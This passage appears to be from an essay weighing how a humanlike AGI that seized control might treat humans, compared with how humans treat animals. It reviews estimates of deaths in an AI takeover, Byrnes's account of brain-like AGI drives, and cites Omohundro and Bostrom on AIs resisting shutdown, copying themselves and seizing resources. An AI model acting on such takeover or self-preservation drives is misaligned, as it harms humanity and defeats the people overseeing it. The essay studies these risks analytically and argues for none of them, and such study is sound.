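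He starts with deaths from industrial expansion. He thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared a little or because someone else, such as aliens they met later, would reward them for it. He then allows a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs were impatient, were in a race or simply failed to act on it. People and organizations hardly ever get around to their smallest priorities, and AIs might not either. Multiplying 85 percent by 80 percent gives a roughly 70 percent chance that AIs would have a small motive and that it would be enough.

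He raises this figure slightly because there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that AIs would care enough about humans to give up more than a thousandth of their resources for them, and because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. He then adds the other causes.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
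| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 15 percent | About 30 percent of people die in expectation |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4 percent | 8 percent chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion hasn't caused extinction | 5 percent | About 25 percent of people die in expectation |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent. In the remaining three quarters of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds about 25 points and brings the expected share of people who die to around 50 percent.

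These are judgments, since nobody has observed an AI takeover or measured any of the inputs. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He has also changed his estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people. In a comment on Soares's post, he first put it at 50 percent. He later said a third, and he suggested 20 percent in an edit to the original comment.

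The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows which estimates a critic would have to dispute. A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. He gave 1 percent each to preferences picked up in training and to bargains with humans in other branches of the universe who had solved alignment. Most of the rest came from possible trade with aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with 12.5 percent, the midpoint of the reader's range, lowers the chance that small motives save humanity from about 70 percent to about 10 percent.

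The reader also argued that kindness and takeover would rarely occur together. An AI would care about humans for their own sake only if a great deal of alignment work had succeeded, he said, and in that case there would probably be no takeover. This argument has some force, but people can be fond of those they rule, and an AI could want power for itself while still preferring that humans live.

### Where slight caring might come from

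Christiano sees many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about humans. Humans would have created it and interacted with it, and its preferences would probably form in a messy way, as human preferences do. He can imagine his confidence that it would care at least slightly being as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent. Another commenter under Soares's post suggested that an AI trained on human culture might acquire a respect for boundaries. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of those who already existed.

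Yudkowsky and Soares disagree in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They suspect that the human tendency to form weak preferences about almost anything we hear of is peculiar to us, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal past. They don't expect AIs to share it, and they doubt that such a preference would survive once an AI began to reflect on and modify itself. Their argument is weaker for a humanlike AGI than for AI in general, because a machine that copied human motives closely enough might copy this tendency too.

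The human example is only mildly encouraging, though, because most people who would hate to see a neighbor beat a cow still buy beef. The rule requires V, the concern for the one harmed, to exceed the gain from the harm, and a concern greater than zero may still fall far short of that.

### Would it eat the dog?

A man who is slightly fond of dogs would pay $20 to save a stray but not $200. He would never think of eating one while he has food in the refrigerator. But if he has not eaten for ten days and a stray is the only food within reach, he will probably kill it, perhaps with regret. He is still as fond of dogs as he ever was, but he might now die if he spares this one.

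An AGI that cares slightly about humans could still exploit them if it needed resources, so it matters whether it would ever be in need. Yudkowsky calculates that all living human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts. That is nearly a quarter of the world's present electricity output, a large share for an AGI that had only today's power stations. If the AGI had captured the Sun's output, the share would be about one part in 480 trillion. Growing food takes much more energy than the food contains, but even with that included, humans would need only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

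Scarcity would therefore be worst at the beginning, when the AGI was also weakest and most likely to have rivals. A patient AGI without competitors could tolerate scarcity and leave humans alone because it expected to have plenty later, but one fighting for its existence could not afford to wait. A little kindness toward humans would protect them best once the AGI had defeated its rivals, and they would have to survive until then.

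Nesov also places much of the danger in this early period. An AGI could kill people while it was desperate for land and power, even if it would have no such need a year later as a mature superintelligence.

### Survival on the cheapest terms

An AI that wanted to keep humans alive using as few resources as possible would not necessarily leave them Earth. Greenblatt thinks that preserving a livable planet would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people physically alive in shelters while the AI boiled the oceans would take less than that. Scanning everyone's brain and running the resulting minds on computers would take even less, around a trillionth. If a livable Earth took a billionth of the AI's resources and the AI was willing to use only a tenth of that on human survival, it would keep the scans and not preserve Earth. Greenblatt counts being scanned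 and run on a computer as death for anyone who wouldn't accept it on reflection.

People who stayed on a livable Earth might not be free either. Humans are a negligible threat to an unrivaled AI partly because it has the resources to guard them, and the guards would at least have to stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence. Shulman argues that the AI could let people leave the solar system and use advanced technology, since this would also take very little of its resources, but the AI would have to want to do so.

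Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of how an AI that cared slightly about humans could still turn out badly for them. It might grant every human wish that fit within a small energy budget, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might put digitized minds in a simulated world and leave them alone there, and the first to master the system would become its dictator until the stars went out. It might also edit humans to suit its other preferences, much as people who love nature might edit out the parasites that eat animals alive. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer any of these as predictions, and in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone.

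If an AI cared about people's prospects as well as their survival, even a billionth of its resources could give them a great deal. A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches Earth, and a billionth of several billion galaxies is several galaxies. But the reader who replied to Greenblatt described an AI with a narrower concern. It counts each human it kills as a loss of 1, each star it uses for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000, and each star it gives to humans as a gain of 10. Such an AI would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but it would not give them any stars because it gains more by using the stars itself.

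## Which needs and drives a humanlike AGI would have

How much an AGI would give up for humans depends on what else it wants. If it is modeled on the brain, its builders will partly decide what it wants. They could leave out hunger, but curiosity would be harder to omit, and the machine would need electricity whatever drives they chose.

### The part that learns and the part that steers

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes assigns more than 90 percent of the human brain, including the cortex and the cerebellum, to the learning subsystem, whose output is useless at first. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains responses built in by evolution. For example, when the body runs short of nourishment, the steering subsystem causes hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduces growth and fertility, and dulls pain.

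Different rewards can make similar learners want very different things. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a human's brainstem rewards high social status. These innate drives are distinct from the plans and goals that people learn. A person who wants to get out of debt had to learn what debt is, because the brainstem has no built-in concept of it, but the wish still comes from innate rewards.

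Byrnes expects that a brain-like AGI would need a curiosity drive to become intelligent at all. He thinks it could do without hunger, pain, disgust, fear of spiders and the social instincts. For the social instincts, he cites high-functioning sociopaths, who can master science and carry out elaborate plans although their instincts differ greatly from most people's. Developers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as one that rewards a rising bank balance.

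In *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, Byrnes considers it likely that researchers will be able to build powerful brain-like AGI before they know how to give it prosocial motives. He thinks that by default they will give it curiosity and a drive to increase something like a bank balance. Such a machine would be brain-like but not humanlike, so the way humans treat pigs would be poor evidence about its motives.

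In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes two ways to do better. The makers of a "controlled" AGI decide what it should try to do, such as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and then shape its rewards to produce that aim. The makers of a "social-instinct" AGI follow his plan to copy and edit human social drives, and rely on them to produce decent aims. Byrnes is somewhat more hopeful that the social-instinct design is feasible, because humans show that such drives can work, whereas there is no natural example of a controlled AGI. He would pursue both designs, and they can overlap.

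Only the social-instinct design would make an AGI humanlike, and its makers would have to choose which human drives to copy. Byrnes warns that competition could lead them to replace generous machines with ruthless and selfish ones.

### The drives one by one

Byrnes discusses some of the drives below at length and others barely at all, so the entries for thirst, play and fear are extrapolations from his approach.

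| Drive | Would a designer have reason to include it? | Harm it has fed in humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunger | Hardly. A machine can read a power gauge and plan ahead | Exploitation of livestock, displacement by fields, and removal of predators and crop pests |
| Thirst | No. Cooling water is just another supply to arrange | Displacement and incidental harm when people drain or divert water |
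| Curiosity | Yes, at least early in training | Gratuitous harm, and exploitation in experiments for industry or medicine |
| Play | Perhaps, to practice skills before they matter | Gratuitous harm, as in blood sports |
| Status | Partly, because wanting approval encourages people to help and follow norms | Gratuitous harm for display, and exploitation for fur and ivory |
| Fear | Perhaps in a mild form, to stop an inexperienced robot from wrecking itself | Obstacle removal, including the killing of harmless snakes |
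| Anger | Little, though a trace might help it understand angry people | Obstacle removal, and gratuitous harm in revenge |
| Compassion | Yes, if anyone learns how to build it | Mostly restrains harm, but feeds obstacle removal when people kill an animal to protect a child |

*AGI Needs Hunger* (2026) disputes the first entry. It argues that AI systems lack any inner pressure to persist or care because they don't have to secure energy to stay alive, and that an AGI will need an "artificial hunger" to have real agency. If so, designers would have to install a material need on purpose. But an AGI that wanted to design solar cells would already have a reason to keep its power on, since it couldn't work without it. And a hunger for electricity would lead it to seek power stations and sunny land rather than human bodies, which would make it more likely to displace humans but not to farm them.

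### Curiosity without hunger

The case for curiosity comes partly from video games. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past several hazards before scoring any points, so a program that learned only from points had almost nothing to learn from. Programs did far better when researchers also rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would need a similar reward early on, when it knows nothing about the world.

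Designers could probably turn off the curiosity drive later. By then, an AGI trying to invent a solar cell would have learned that new information helps, and would look for it without enjoying it. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* similarly argues that an AI can act curious to get things done without valuing curiosity for its own sake the way people do.

If designers left hunger out of a humanlike AGI but kept curiosity, the laboratory would become a better precedent for how it would treat humans, at least relative to the factory farm. If hunger had caused 95 percent of some harm and curiosity 5 percent, removing hunger would cut the total by 95 percent, and curiosity would account for all the harm that remained. Laboratories do use far fewer animals than farms, though a much more powerful machine might experiment on a much larger scale.

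Byrnes suspects that curiosity alone would not be enough, because an AGI might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. He expects designers to add a drive to pay attention to human speech and activity, which would direct the AGI's curiosity toward people. Human curiosity about animals has had mixed results for them, since zoologists have both dissected apes and campaigned to protect them.

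*A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* rejects the hope that a curious AI would keep humans around to learn about them, because there are more efficient ways to satisfy a curiosity drive. An AGI might learn faster from simulated people, or from experiments that free people would refuse to take part in. It could also lose interest in humans, because a reward for novelty shrinks as a subject becomes familiar, and humans might become familiar to a superintelligence quite soon.

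### Sympathy and approval

In his 2025 posts on social drives, Byrnes proposes that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces several kinds of social reward. If your brain treats someone as a friend, their happiness feels good to you and their suffering feels bad, which he calls Sympathy Reward. If the friend is thinking about you, their good opinion of you is rewarding in itself and their bad opinion is painful, which he calls Approval Reward. With enemies these reactions reverse, so their suffering feels good and picking a fight with them is attractive. The circuit is hypothetical, and no one has yet found the neurons that would switch it between friend and enemy.

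*Social drives 1* lists several ways for sympathy to fail. People may not think about the sufferer, may see them as a thing or an enemy, may persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine, or may see the sufferer as unimportant. Byrnes thinks that bodily arousal on seeing another person multiplies the sympathy one feels, and that this arousal roughly tracks how much seems to be at stake with that person. If designers copied this multiplier faithfully, an AGI might feel less for humans as it came to depend on them less. Nesov argues that being useless to an AGI would protect humans, but his argument also requires the AGI to have a small kindness toward them, which their uselessness could weaken in a machine with this multiplier.

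Making an AGI more sympathetic would not solve the problem. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that an AGI with strong sympathy and nothing to balance it would strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He thinks Approval Reward counteracts this tendency in humans by making people want to respect one another's wishes and live up to social norms.

The desire for approval also leads to the pursuit of status. Byrnes imagines a superintelligence that brainwashes humans into adoring it and then alters their brains so they can adore it even more. It would be harming people for admiration, with no material gain. He attributes the wish to be feared to a different circuit, so designers might be able to include a desire for approval without a desire to dominate.

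A wish for approval might also stop restraining an AGI that humans could no longer catch or shame. Byrnes replies that people reward themselves by imagining how they look to others, perhaps 10,000 times a day by his guess in *Social drives 2*, and that this grows into pride in being honest or kind. He believes such pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain setups. He supports this largely with introspection and a few examples, such as Lee Kuan Yew, who he says stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years in power, though it is easy to think of rulers who did not.

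Designers might remove spite by fixing the circuit permanently on "friend". Byrnes points out that such an AGI could still fight bullies out of sympathy for their victims. However, people seem to understand an emotion in others partly by briefly simulating it, so an AGI that had never felt spite might be bad at understanding it in others. In *Social drives 2*, he reluctantly suggests that the AGI might need a little spite, possibly only during training.

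Researchers disagree about whether compassion would arise in an AGI without being designed. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally when a brain learns to predict its own rewards, because someone else's pain resembles one's own. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If he is right, designers have to build compassion deliberately, and rewards don't always produce the behavior they intend. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives the example of a penalty for lying, which in practice penalizes getting caught. A reward for human happiness might similarly train an AGI to make people look happy, whether or not they are.

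### Does kindness fade with dissimilarity?

A reader raised a further problem with Byrnes's plan to copy human social instincts. People have a lot of empathy for other people, less for apes, and still less for other mammals, billions of which are factory-farmed without most people minding. They probably have even less for octopuses and almost none for microbes. The reader guessed that even Paul Christiano, his example of a good person, worries little about microorganisms. If the human instinct is to be kind to others in proportion to their similarity to oneself, an AGI with that instinct would be kind to similar AGIs. Designers would have to separate the kindness from its dependence on similarity, and no human provides an example of kindness toward something so different and so much weaker.

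Byrnes doubted that similarity was the cause. Dogs can be nice to humans and goats, which look, sound and smell unlike dogs. He suggested that people like elephants because of their cute faces and the way they move. He thinks the brainstem uses simple tests to detect what is probably a person. Its face detector seems to respond mainly to three dark blobs in an inverted triangle. Designers could replace such tests with an ordinary image classifier and set it to respond to whatever they chose, even making an AGI that found cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting.

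This is a good answer to the claim that an AGI must feel for humans only what humans feel for microbes. But a cute face isn't enough to protect an animal. Piglets can trigger sympathy, and people can still ignore it because they want to eat pork. An AGI might also deal with most humans as entries in a database and never see their faces. Byrnes offers a partial answer to that problem. He thinks the brain's rewards generalize to thoughts, so a person can worry about a spider they can't see or feel for a friend who is suffering far away. It is unclear whether an AGI's sympathy would extend in this way to eight billion strangers.

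He had other worries even at the time. An AGI might need many live conversations to develop adult social emotions, which would make training slow and expensive, and removing envy without damaging the other emotions might be impossible. A classifier that responded too readily would also be a serious problem, since the AGI might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he lists the wrong "moral circle" as one of the main ways his approach could fail.

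### Needs that come with any goal

An AGI would have some needs no matter which drives its makers chose. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. It would need no instinct to do these things, because it can't play chess while switched off and plays better with more computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), similarly listed self-preservation, better technology and acquiring resources among the instrumental goals that agents with almost any final goal would share.

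A humanlike AGI's material needs would be energy, chips, space and security. It would strictly need some electricity, because without it the machine stops, but it would need electricity for a millionth copy only in the broad sense. Needing energy and space would give it a motive to displace humans. Needing chips might give it a reason to exploit human workers until robots could run the factories.

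An AGI that wants security has a motive to remove obstacles, and leaving out fear and anger would do less to prevent this than one might hope. A fearless AGI could still work out that people might switch it off. It would have no reason to attack anyone who posed no threat, so it would probably be more selective than a frightened person, who may kill a harmless snake. But humans who could build a rival AGI would be a threat, at least early on.

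### Appetites with and without a ceiling

One commenter on LessWrong wrote that food is now abundant because a person can eat only so much, but that an AGI would always want more computing hardware because it could fill any spare hardware with copies of itself. If it behaved as humans do when resources are scarce, it would destroy human habitat just as humans destroy the habitats of other species.

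Hunger has a built-in limit. Byrnes describes two nearby groups of neurons that inhibit each other, one active when an animal is hungry and the other when it is full. But a full stomach doesn't limit how much land people use. Someone who eats 2,500 calories a day needs 2,500 calories of crops if they eat only crops, but more than 8,000 if a third of their diet is chicken, because chickens return about an eighth of the calories in their feed.

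The limit on human consumption is even higher if we include other material wants. The average person uses roughly 2,400 watts of energy in all forms, about 24 times what the body runs on, and the average American uses about 9,000. The population has also grown about eightfold since 1800. Still, energy use per American peaked in the 1970s and birth rates have fallen in most countries, which suggests that there is a limit. For humans as a group, that limit is higher and less firm than the comparison suggests, and it depends on people choosing to have fewer children, whereas an AGI could copy itself in minutes and wouldn't have to raise the copy.

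Whether a humanlike AGI's demand for computing has a limit depends on what it wants the computing for. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described an AI that wants only to make a million paperclips. It might keep using resources after making them, because it could never be certain that it had counted correctly. If each recount halves the chance of an error, that chance is below one in a trillion after 40 recounts, and another recount is worth less than a trillionth of the goal. An AI with no other concerns would keep counting, but one that cared even slightly about humans would stop before it took their land. Slight concern for humans therefore protects them much better from an AI whose goal can be almost fully met than from one that values its billionth data center as much as its first.

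Curiosity may belong to the second kind, because answers tend to raise new questions. One of Byrnes's correspondents argued that hunger, thirst and similar drives saturate too quickly to train most of a brain, and that the main learning signal is closer to empowerment, a reward for having more influence over what happens next. Byrnes disagreed and thought a curious learner could discover for itself that influence is useful. If the correspondent is right, a designer who copied how the brain learns would give the AGI an open-ended desire for influence, even after leaving out every appetite that leads people to farm animals.

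Competition can remove a ceiling too. An AGI that would be content with ten data centers may want twenty if its rival has fifteen.

### Copied minds that pay rent

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, examines a future in which machines have all the human drives. Its "ems" are emulations of particular human brains, made by scanning each brain in detail and running the resulting model on a computer. They remember human lives and feel human affection and envy. They don't have to go hungry or fall ill, but they do have to pay for hardware, power and cooling.

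Hanson expects ems' wages to fall close to what it costs to run them, so they would live near subsistence even though they don't need food. Suppose an em accountant earns $1 an hour on hardware that rents for 60 cents an hour. Anyone who makes another copy can profit from the difference, so copying continues until accountants earn little more than 60 cents. If the rent then rises to 70 cents, the accountant can no longer afford to run at full speed. It can run more slowly, since a mind at a tenth of the speed costs roughly a tenth as much, but it may then lose its job to a faster copy.

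They would therefore strictly need things that humans own, such as land and energy sources, and would have very little to spare for kindness. Hanson nevertheless expects many humans to live comfortably on their investments, though those without assets or charity could starve. He compares humans to retirees. Workers today rarely kill retirees for their savings, partly because the same laws protect everyone's property.

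That argument is reasonable for minds that save and own property, and it relies more on institutions than on compassion. But workers expect to grow old themselves, while no em expects to become a biological human. The laws would also have to last for what ems would experience as a long time. Hanson thinks the era might be over in a year or two, but an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience two years as 2,000 years.

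## Counts of animals harmed, sorted by purpose

The argument from need also depends on its first premise, that most harm done by humans served a material need. For animals, we can check this premise against yearly counts of deaths. People kill so many fish and chickens for food that the premise seems true, at least on the broad reading of need. But some kinds of harm are much easier to count than others, and the result also depends on whether we count deaths, species or suffering.

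### Deaths per year

The best figures come from slaughterhouses, and the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization collects them from governments. *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, puts the 2024 total at 87.9 billion land animals. Most were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than sheep, pigs and cows combined. The total grew by 1.85 percent in a year, about twice as fast as the human population. People tend to eat more meat as their incomes rise, so strict need can't explain that growth.

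Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that these figures leave out the male chicks that the egg industry kills. There are several billion of them a year, and they will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Their deaths count as exploitation because the industry hatches them in the course of getting eggs from their sisters. But each chick is killed because it has no use and would have to be fed, which suggests that humans could be at risk if they stopped being useful to an AGI.

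Governments report fish catches by weight, so researchers have to estimate the number of fish. Mood and Brooke (2024), in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, collected typical weights for hundreds of species and divided the FAO's tonnages by them. They estimated that the 2019 catch of 79.4 million tonnes contained 980 billion to 1.9 trillion fish, with an average weight between 41 and 81 grams. Brooke works for a group that campaigns for farm animals, but six alternative ways of choosing the weights gave similar results, and a seventh only widened the range.

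More than half of the wild fish caught in 2010 were made into fishmeal and oil, and fish farms use most of both. People therefore don't eat most of the wild fish they kill, although these deaths still help to produce food. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of farmed fish killed in 2019 at 78 to 171 billion, excluding those that died before slaughter.

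Laboratories kill far fewer animals than farms do, though nobody knows how many. Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal testing, estimates that research used 192.1 million animals in 2015. About 80 million of them were in experiments, and the rest include animals that laboratories killed for their tissues or bred and never used. The group attributes 14.6 million experiments to the United States. But Carbone (2021), in *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories*, estimated that American laboratories use 111.5 million rats and mice a year. He obtained records from 16 large institutions, where rats and mice made up 99.3 percent of the mammals, and applied that share to the 780,070 other mammals that American laboratories had reported. If he is right, the group's world total could be several times too low. Even a billion laboratory animals would be about 1 percent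 of the land animals that farms kill.

Hunted animals are harder still to count. The FAO recorded 1.98 million tonnes of game meat in 2019 without saying which animals it came from. At 20 kilograms of meat per animal, that would be about 100 million animals, and at 2 kilograms, about a billion. Fur farms kill around 20 million animals a year, mostly mink and foxes.

People also kill many animals as a side effect of other activities. Fishing boats threw back about 8.4 million tonnes of unwanted catch in 2019, much of it dead or dying. If the discarded animals weighed about as much on average as the fish that boats kept, there were 100 to 200 billion of them. *Bird–building collisions in the United States* (Loss, Will and colleagues, 2014) estimated that 365 to 988 million birds a year die by flying into American buildings. *Roadkill risk and population vulnerability in European birds and mammals*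 (Grilo, Koroleva and colleagues, 2020) estimated that about 194 million birds and 29 million mammals die on Europe's roads each year. *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture* (Fischer and Lamey, 2018) considered an estimate that growing crops kills 7.3 billion animals a year in the United States, and concluded that it was probably much too high because it extrapolates from a few small studies.

| Activity | Deaths per year | Place and year | Motive |
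| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catching wild fish | 980 billion to 1.9 trillion | World, 2019 | Exploitation |
| Farming fish | 78 to 171 billion | World, 2019 | Exploitation |
| Farming land animals | 88 billion | World, 2024 | Exploitation |
| Hunting for meat | Perhaps 100 million to 1 billion | World, 2019 | Exploitation, partly gratuitous |
| Laboratory research | 192 million or more | World, 2015 | Exploitation, partly from curiosity |
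| Farming fur | About 20 million | World, recent years | Exploitation, partly for display |
| Killing insects with pesticides | No reliable count, probably trillions | World | Obstacle removal, partly incidental |
| Discarding unwanted catch | Perhaps 100 to 200 billion | World, 2019 | Incidental |
| Growing and harvesting crops | 7.3 billion at most | United States | Incidental, partly obstacle removal |
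| Putting up buildings | 365 to 988 million birds | United States | Incidental |
| Driving | 223 million birds and mammals | Europe | Incidental |

The table has no row for displacement because nobody counts the animals that die when people clear land. People cut down roughly 10 million hectares of forest a year. If each hectare held 1,000 birds, mammals, reptiles and frogs, and all of them died, that would add 10 billion deaths a year. The table also omits vertebrates that people kill as pests, such as poisoned mice and the wolves and sparrows killed in campaigns against them.

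If we take the middle of each range and leave out insects, exploitation kills about 1.65 trillion animals a year, nearly all of them fish. The other rows, plus the guess for cleared forest, come to about 170 billion, so exploitation accounts for around 90 percent of the total. The road, building and harvest figures cover only part of the world, but the other causes together would have to be nearly ten times larger to match exploitation.

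Counting insects could easily overturn this result. The world has about 16 trillion square meters of cropland. If spraying killed one insect per square meter on a tenth of that land, 1.6 trillion insects would die, and exploitation's share of all deaths would fall to about 48 percent. At 100 insects per square meter, the share would be about 1 percent.

A farmer who sprays aphids has no use for them but kills them anyway to save his wheat, so the killing serves a material need. The first premise therefore still holds quite well on the broad reading of need when insects are counted. But counting them also means that most victims were not useful to the people who harmed them.

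### How many species people use

*Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* (Darimont, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) counts species instead of deaths. It uses records from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard list of threatened species. For 46,755 vertebrate species, it reports whether people take the animals from the wild, dead or alive, and for what purpose.

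People use 14,663 of these vertebrate species, or 31 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *About 1 in 3 vertebrate species are used, eaten or traded* reports that people kill about 55 percent of the used species for food and keep about 55 percent as pets. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some species have several uses. Jaguars eat nine species of vertebrates, while people use 2,707 species within the jaguar's range.

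People use fish mainly for food, which accounts for 72 percent of the exploited fish species. On land, people use 74 percent of the exploited species as pets or display animals and only 39 percent as food. UKCEH (2023), the British ecology institute that helped lead the study, reports that this ratio of almost two to one surprised the researchers. Sport hunters and collectors of trophies and ornaments target 8 percent of the exploited land species.

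Someone who buys a wild parrot usually wants company, beauty or something to show off. None of these is a material need, so the trade is exploitation without material need. Extending the broad sense of need to cover them would weaken the second premise, because a curious AGI might want specimens and a sociable one might want companions.

The pet figures are much less important than they look, however, because the IUCN's records show whether people use a species, not how many animals they take. A rare frog that collectors buy 50 times a year counts as one species, and so does the anchoveta, a small fish from the coast of Peru and Chile that made up about 28 percent of the wild catch in 2000–2019, or roughly 450 billion fish a year. The count excludes chickens because it covers only animals taken from the wild. The study is good evidence that people want animals for many purposes, but it can't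 show which purpose kills the most animals.

Heavy use does not necessarily threaten a species either. People kill more fish than all other vertebrates combined, yet 6 percent of exploited fish species are at risk of extinction with human use as a recognized threat, compared with 36 percent of exploited mammals. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) found that only four genera of ray-finned fishes, the group that includes nearly all food fish, had gone extinct in 500 years, or 0.08 percent of the total. Most of the genera that people have wiped out were mammals and birds.

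### What drives species extinct

Researchers disagree about how much extinction comes from taking animals directly and how much from taking their land. *The ravages of guns, nets and bulldozers* (Maxwell, Fuller and colleagues, 2016) covers the threats that the IUCN lists for nearly 8,700 threatened or near-threatened species. Overexploitation, which includes logging as well as hunting and fishing, affected 72 percent of them, and farming affected 62 percent. Many species face both, and a count of threats doesn't establish which one does more damage.

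In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) combined studies that had compared different causes of biodiversity loss. They ranked changes in land and sea use first, direct exploitation second and pollution third. Climate change and introduced species had significantly smaller effects than the top two. In the oceans, however, they found that exploitation and climate change cause most of the damage, which makes sense because people fish the open sea but don't farm it.

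The order is different again for extinct species. The ecologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens examined 912 plant and animal species that went extinct over the past 500 years. Species introduced to islands caused most of these extinctions, but habitat destruction is now the main threat, according to the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*. Nearly two thirds of the species lived on islands, and almost a quarter in Hawaii alone, according to Butler Nature's *what new extinction data reveal about the state of life on earth* (2025). The IUCN has assessed only about 7.5 percent of known plant and animal species, so many extinctions have probably gone unrecorded, especially among small invertebrates.

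Of the five motives, direct taking falls under exploitation, and most habitat destruction falls under displacement. Most losses to introduced species are incidental. Ships brought mosquitoes to Hawaii, and the mosquitoes later spread malaria among native birds that had no resistance to it. Nobody wanted those birds dead or gained anything from their deaths. Some introductions were deliberate. In the 1950s, officials in Hawaii released a predatory snail to control another snail that was damaging crops, and it also ate native snails. The officials were trying to remove an obstacle, and the harm to native snails was incidental.

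The first premise is therefore weakest for species that are already extinct, because nobody needed most of them to die. It is stronger for species threatened today, since people clear land to meet material needs.

Nesov points out that humans would be easy to notice and to spare, which makes the island extinctions a poor precedent. Nobody who landed a ship in Hawaii knew about avian malaria, and keeping every mosquito and rat off every island would have taken enormous effort. His point applies less well to habitat loss, because people often clear a forest after biologists have told them what lives in it.

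### Mammals by weight

The total weight of living animals, or biomass, gives an idea of how useful and useless species have fared over thousands of years. *Circling the drain* estimates that the world's vertebrates weighed about 300 million tons 11,000 years ago, and that nearly all were wild. By 2015 they weighed 1,850 million tons, of which 76 percent was domesticated animals, 23 percent humans and 1 percent wildlife. The figures leave out birds, amphibians and some marine mammals. By these estimates, wildlife fell about 94 percent, from almost 300 million tons to less than 20 million, while livestock grew from almost nothing to about 1,400 million.

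Other estimates differ a good deal. In 2023, the biologist Lior Greenspoon and colleagues put wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes, livestock at about 630 million and humans at about 390 million. Critics extrapolated from local population densities and estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 wild species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues answered in *Reply to Santini et al* (2024) that about 85 percent of that weight came from only ten species and that the method implied implausibly large populations. Even at 55 million tonnes, wild land mammals would be outweighed by livestock more than eleven times.

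The prehistoric figure is much less certain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* notes that the scientist behind a widely used estimate chose the inputs he found most reasonable. The paper suggests that wild herbivores were once more abundant than such figures imply, which would mean they have declined even more.

Cattle illustrate both trends. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627 after centuries of hunting and competition with livestock for pasture. Its domesticated descendants now number about 1.5 billion. The lineage survived and grew because it was useful to people, but farmers slaughter beef steers at a year or two of age and separate many dairy cows from their calves within a day of birth. Chickens are even more numerous and probably have worse lives.

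These trends are connected, because people often cleared wild animals' land to make room for useful ones. Wild oxen in medieval Europe lost their forests, while their farmed relatives had many descendants but little freedom. Most large wild animals escaped the fate of farmed ones, as Nesov expects humans to, but their numbers still collapsed.

### Counting suffering

Mood and Brooke note that people often measure an animal welfare problem by multiplying the number of animals by how badly and how long they suffer. Wild fish lead every count of vertebrate deaths, but people affect most of them only at the end of their lives. Capture can take many hours, and fish that reach the deck alive usually suffocate or die when workers gut them. Some stay conscious for an hour or more. A meat chicken spends its whole life on a farm, typically about six weeks, or 1,000 hours.

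The table below compares the hours that animals spend under human control or dying from human activity. The hours per animal are rough assumptions. The five-hour figure allows for a slow capture, and the figures for farmed animals are based on many farmed fish living for about a year and most farmed land animals being meat chickens.

| Group | Deaths per year | Hours per animal | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
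| Wild fish | 1.44 trillion | 5 | 7 trillion |
| Farmed fish | 124 billion | 8,760 | 1,090 trillion |
| Farmed land animals | 88 billion | 1,000 | 88 trillion |
| Discarded catch | 150 billion | 5 | 0.8 trillion |
| Insects, at one per square meter on a tenth of cropland | 1.6 trillion | 5 | 8 trillion |

Wild fish drop from first place among vertebrates to third. Farmed fish come first if every hour is equally bad, but we know little about how a carp in a pond feels on an ordinary day. If only a twentieth of a farmed fish's hours were bad, and all of a chicken's were, chickens would come first.

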